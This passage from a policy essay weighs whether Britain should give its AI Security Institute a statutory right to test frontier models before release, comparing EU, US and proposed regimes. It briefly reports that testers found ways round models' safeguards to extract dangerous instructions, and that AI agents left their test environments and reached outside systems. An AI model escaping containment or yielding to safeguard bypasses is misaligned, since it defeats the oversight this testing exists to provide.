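Amodei would also require every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, who would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

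This would solve the EU's timing problem, since testers could examine a model well before launch. It wouldn't remove personal ties and might create more, because evaluators who spend months in a lab's offices will get to know its staff. But the lab would have to admit evaluators whether it liked them or not. Much would depend on whether the government or the lab chose them.

Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that doesn't follow them can endanger the public even if all the others do. Anthropic has nonetheless adopted some voluntarily. It has started to work with embedded evaluators, and it waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve later models. These measures are a burden to the company, and it can drop them at any time.

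Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to win enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might be willing to cooperate on safety. A compulsory federal test looks unlikely before 2029, unless the president changes his mind.

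The table compares these instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Before or after release | Depth of access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | After; before is disputed | Documents and information only | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force, enforceable since August 2026, no known use | After; before is disputed | Up to the weights and whatever employees can see | The same fine; in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market |
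| EU code of practice | In force for companies that sign | Before and after | "Appropriate access" for evaluators the company chooses | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports due at release, incident notices at any time | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
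| US executive order and August framework | In place, voluntary | Before, for up to 30 days | Unpublished; hacking tests on closed models | None |
| Amodei's outline | Proposed | Before and after, including internal use | Compulsory outside tests, and roughly an employee's access for embedded evaluators | The government could block training, internal use or release |

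## Arguments for and against replacing goodwill with a legal right

Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not passed them, and the UK institute still depended on the labs' goodwill for access. The debate over the promised rules is a good record of the arguments for and against a legal right of access.

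### The missing bill

After the election, the government replied to the report in which MPs had complained about the labs' slow start. According to SCL's summary for technology lawyers, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it agreed that AI needs its own legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding regulations. It also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, with the aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers. A statutory footing makes a public body harder to abolish, because Parliament has to agree, but it doesn't give that body a legal right of access to labs' models.

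Ministers soon became less keen on the idea. When an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute in March 2025, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, gave a written answer restating the government's ambition to legislate. Four months later, when another MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that approach, existing regulators supervise the businesses that use AI in their sectors, such as finance or health.

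MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, still thought a draft law could appear by April or May 2026 if consultation began in late October. On 28 October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, answered a question about compulsory testing by writing that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers. He did not mention a bill. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in May 2026 where the AI Bill was, Narayan talked about the government's plan for economic growth from AI, according to Westminster Brief.

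The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls regulation at the point of use adaptable and grounded in context, but adds that many regulators lack the powers, money and expertise they need, and that frontier models may call for something more centralised. A health regulator can judge whether a hospital uses a chatbot safely, but it is not equipped to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

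In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out to Narayan that Britain has no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine. He defended the combination of testing by the institute before release and enforcement afterwards as "an appropriate starting position". On that view, the institute provides most of the official scrutiny a model gets before launch, with the developer's permission.

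### Narayan's defence

On 16 June 2026, days after American export controls had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, members of the House of Lords questioned the government about AI and national security. One peer said that the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the peer's account of the testing and release. She replied that the institute had tested both models, that the government had advised British companies on the risks, and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with those risks.

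The peer was asking for more than a right of access. The institute already had access to these models, so a law guaranteeing it would not have changed the launch. To act on a bad result, the government would need a separate power to stop a release, which would be a much bigger step.

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked him whether it was satisfactory to rely on the good graces of the Americans. Narayan answered that the outcome mattered more than the mechanism. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access to models because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI,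 and that it had got this through "capability, not statute", by building an institute the companies wanted to work with. He argued that anyone proposing to change a working system should have to show that Britain would keep its access. He did not rule out a statute later.

His facts were broadly right, but they don't show that a statute would fail, because hardly anyone had tried one. The EU's power to demand access became enforceable only on 2 August, more than three weeks after he spoke. He also described Britain's access as "very tenuous", which is a reason to want a firmer arrangement. He asked the committee to judge the system by its outcome, and less than eight weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute.

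Maynard also criticized the quality of the access. He said the institute could not verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee details. Both could be right, since a lab can share every model and still leave too little time to test them properly.

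Five days after the hearing, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator for AI developers. It would have powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised the UK institute's technical ability, but thought its reliance on cooperation and its distance from any regulator left a gap between finding risks and preventing them. Ritchie made a similar case in August in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, writing that the UK institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but has no powers to respond if the developer does nothing.

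### The autumn of 2026

Several incidents in July, in which AI agents left their test environments and reached outside systems, intensified the debate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On the same day, Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and complained that developers were too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models.

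Narayan's language grew firmer. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026). By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest aim of learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. On her account, it would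 let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refused. A developer could fall under the clause as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would probably have only one day to scrutinise the amendment.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause is poorly suited to testing models before release, because it applies to a developer once a British organisation uses one of its models. The largest labs would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether officials could then demand the next model as well as the one in use. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed a more direct clause. According to an amendment paper on the UK Parliament website, it would give the institute itself "standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

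In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, and listed the lack of a power to halt deployment separately. It also wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation that had made the institute's work possible, so it evidently thought Britain could keep that cooperation while adding statutory powers.

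Andy Burnham, the prime minister, moved a little closer to the committee's position on 30 November. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, one of his four principles was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks. He didn't say whether a lab could turn the experts away. He said some people in the labs had told him intervention was needed.

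### What a right would add

A legal right would matter most with companies that don't want to cooperate. Nobody has confirmed that Meta or xAI ever gave the institute early access to a model. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained that the institute's testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The example is slightly unfair, because the institute mainly tests for other dangers. But if xAI never submitted Grok, the institute had no chance to find anything, however skilled or friendly its staff were.

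The formula for when a lab should share a model shows what a penalty adds. Without a law, the lab shares if what it gains by skipping a test, c, is no more than the value of future cooperation. With a law, it also has to consider a fine F, which it has some probability p of paying:

c ≤ δb/(1 − δ) + pF

For a lab that sees no value in cooperation, b is zero and only the fine counts. For a friendly lab, the fine is a kind of insurance. Take the earlier example in which the lab's trusted contact may leave, so that the limit on c falls from 9 to 1.5, and suppose that skipping the test is worth 4. The lab would share while the contact was secure but not once the contact might leave. If there is an even chance of a fine worth 10, the limits rise to 14 and 6.5, and the lab shares in both situations. (All these numbers are invented.)

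Supporters of a law can therefore argue that it would still apply after the people who maintain the relationship leave. The argument is sound in theory, but recent history supports it only modestly. The labs kept sharing models after Rishi Sunak and Elizabeth Kelly left government, so departures do not seem to be the main threat to access.

Equal treatment is a better reason for a legal right. At present, a lab that submits its model for testing accepts a delay that a rival can avoid by not submitting. A statute could put the same duty on both, though enforcement would probably be uneven. A British court can enforce an order against London-based Google DeepMind more easily than against a company with little property or staff in the country. The institute would also have to choose which models to examine, because it could not give every developer the weeks of attention that OpenAI got in 2025.

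A right of access would also make it easier to publish bad news, because a lab could no longer cut off the institute for writing a harsh report. But findings can stay private for other reasons. The US centre stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026, possibly because of political pressure, while the labs were still sharing models with it. To get more published, Parliament would need to add a duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, and protect the institute from ministers as well as companies.

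### What it could cost

Opponents worry that a lab with a legal duty would do only what the law required. Macaulay found the same danger in detailed contracts between manufacturers. Much of the best access so far, such as the special configurations OpenAI built for the institute, has been hard to specify in advance.

The formula partly supports this worry. Suppose half of what a lab gains from cooperation is the list of flaws from a basic test. If the law guarantees that test, the lab will get the list even if it refuses every extra, so refusing puts only the other half of b at risk. With δ at 0.9, the most it would sacrifice to keep providing the extras falls from 9 to 4.5. That weakens the lab's incentive, but the extras are still worth providing unless they are very burdensome. The statute could also require some of them, as the EU's July regulation does. A regulation can guarantee testers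 access to a model, though it cannot make engineers answer questions about it candidly.

A related fear is that labs would talk to the institute through lawyers instead of engineers. If a test result could lead to a fine, a sensible company would have its lawyers check each answer before sending it. RUSI found that labs were already wary of the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. However, lawyers have probably been involved since the first voluntary agreements, and Parliament could reduce the problem by keeping the testers apart from the enforcers. A separate regulator could order a lab to give the institute access to its model, while the institute ran the test and discussed the results with the lab's engineers. Some findings would still have to reach the regulator, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint was that findings do not lead to action. It might be reasonable to pass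 on only serious risks that a lab has failed to fix by a deadline.

Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. In 2023 the institute could plan its tests around a chat window, but by 2026 the most worrying systems were agents that could use tools, passwords and the internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a testing law would have to specify whether it covered only the model or also the agent with all its permissions. A law that covered only the model could miss the most dangerous part of the product.

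The usual remedy is to put a broad duty in the Act and the technical details in regulations that ministers can update. The government did this in its cyber amendment, and the Commission did much the same in Europe. Smith complained that this gives ministers a lot of discretion and Parliament less chance to object. But an Act that spelled everything out would be harder to update, and an outdated minimum seems better than none if the labs remain free to exceed it.

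The most serious objection is that companies might keep their models out of Britain. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She treats this as evidence that regulation does harm. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain most of its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and other European laws probably explain part of that gap. The figures also combine short delays with refusals to release, and most of the releases came before the EU could fine anyone under its new powers, so they don't show what a strict testing law would do.

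Losing a model would hurt Britain more than the percentage suggests if that model was the best at finding software flaws, because British companies would have to defend themselves without a tool that attackers elsewhere might be using. But an AI company would lose a lot by leaving a wealthy market, so a threat to withdraw over a short test would not be very believable. The threat would be more believable if Britain demanded model weights, as it did without success in 2023.

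### When a lab shares late

A British statute could help most when a lab shares its model only after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parliament could require developers to notify the institute a fixed time before offering a model in Britain and to give it a working version for a minimum number of days. The law would need to define release to include any offer to the public, or a lab could avoid the duty by calling its launch "experimental". It would also need to cover updates, since a lab could submit an early version and then change the model substantially before customers got it.

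Such a law could not set the launch date in other countries. A lab in a hurry could release its model in America on Monday and in Britain three weeks later, after the institute had finished testing it. Anyone outside Britain could then use the model to attack British computers before the institute had found its flaws.

A lab in a hurry might treat a British fine as a business expense, as it might an EU one. An order to keep the model off the British market until testing was finished would give the lab a stronger reason to plan ahead, because it would have to explain the delay to British customers. The institute would still need to be quick and predictable, because if its tests regularly overran, ministers would come under pressure to allow models to be released before testing was finished.

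### When a foreign government forbids sharing

A statute would be much less effective if the lab's own government blocked access. A British law tied to British sales would not have applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, because at first only American organisations could use the model. The committee said in November that companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the most advanced models.

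If an American company did offer the model in Britain, the result would depend on whether the US government had asked or ordered it not to share the model. The company could cite its British legal duty as a reason to decline an informal request, so a statute might help a lab that wanted to share. But the White House could replace the request with an export control like the one it imposed in June, and the company would almost certainly obey that even if Britain fined it. It could also avoid the British duty by withdrawing the product from Britain.

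Britain could respond by barring the model until its own testers had examined it. This would keep an untested system out of British hospitals and power stations, but it would also deny British users the model because of an American decision, and the institute would learn nothing more about it. Britain also lacks a good substitute. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that the country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The researchers propose developing advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, through a consortium like the one behind Airbus. Britain could then test at least one advanced model without American permission, but building it would take years and would not give Britain access to any American model.

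An agreement between governments would address the problem more directly. Narayan's lobbying in Washington may have helped restore access in October, and Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to start work on "global guardrails". An agreement could set out when, and for how long, one country may withhold a model from another's testers. It would still depend on goodwill, though between governments rather than between a lab and an institute.

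### Middle courses

Parliament could make a basic level of access compulsory and leave the rest to agreement. A developer might have to give notice of a launch and supply both the customer version and a helpful-only version for 20 working days, as in the EU's code. Access to weights, fine-tuning and unfinished models would remain voluntary. This would deal with late sharing and reluctant companies without requiring the access that labs most fear giving. Its main weakness is that testers could still feel obliged to please a lab to get this deeper access. They would be free to publish the results of the basic test, but might feel less free to publish what they learned from the voluntary access.

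Britain could also help outside evaluators. RUSI distinguishes government access from the access that independent evaluators need. A law could guarantee government access, while shared standards could make independent access easier to arrange. Hurel and colleagues want industry, government and researchers to develop a common framework together. A lab could still refuse access, but it would find it harder to give administrative difficulty as the reason.

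Some improvements need no new law. Ministers could name the developers that don't submit their models, as MPs asked in a 2024 statement on Wired-Gov. They could also publish a list of tested models, adding each one after its launch, when its existence is no longer secret, and record how many days the institute had and which versions it saw. Google's behaviour after the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that such publicity can work, at least on a company that cares about its reputation in Britain.

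The government could go further and publish its access agreements with the labs, leaving out commercial and security details. Each agreement could require a lab to give the institute a month's notice before a major release and, say, three months' notice before it stopped sharing models. If another government told the lab to hold a model back, the lab would have to report this at once unless the law forbade it. These terms would be useful even if no court enforced them. In September 2026, a notice clause would have given Narayan a reason to start lobbying earlier and a specific broken promise to complain about.

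If agreements are published, companies may accept only vague terms because they know that journalists will hold them to the text. The Bletchley Park statement was vague in this way. A published agreement would be of little use unless it specified the number of days' notice, the length of the test and the versions of the model that the institute could use.
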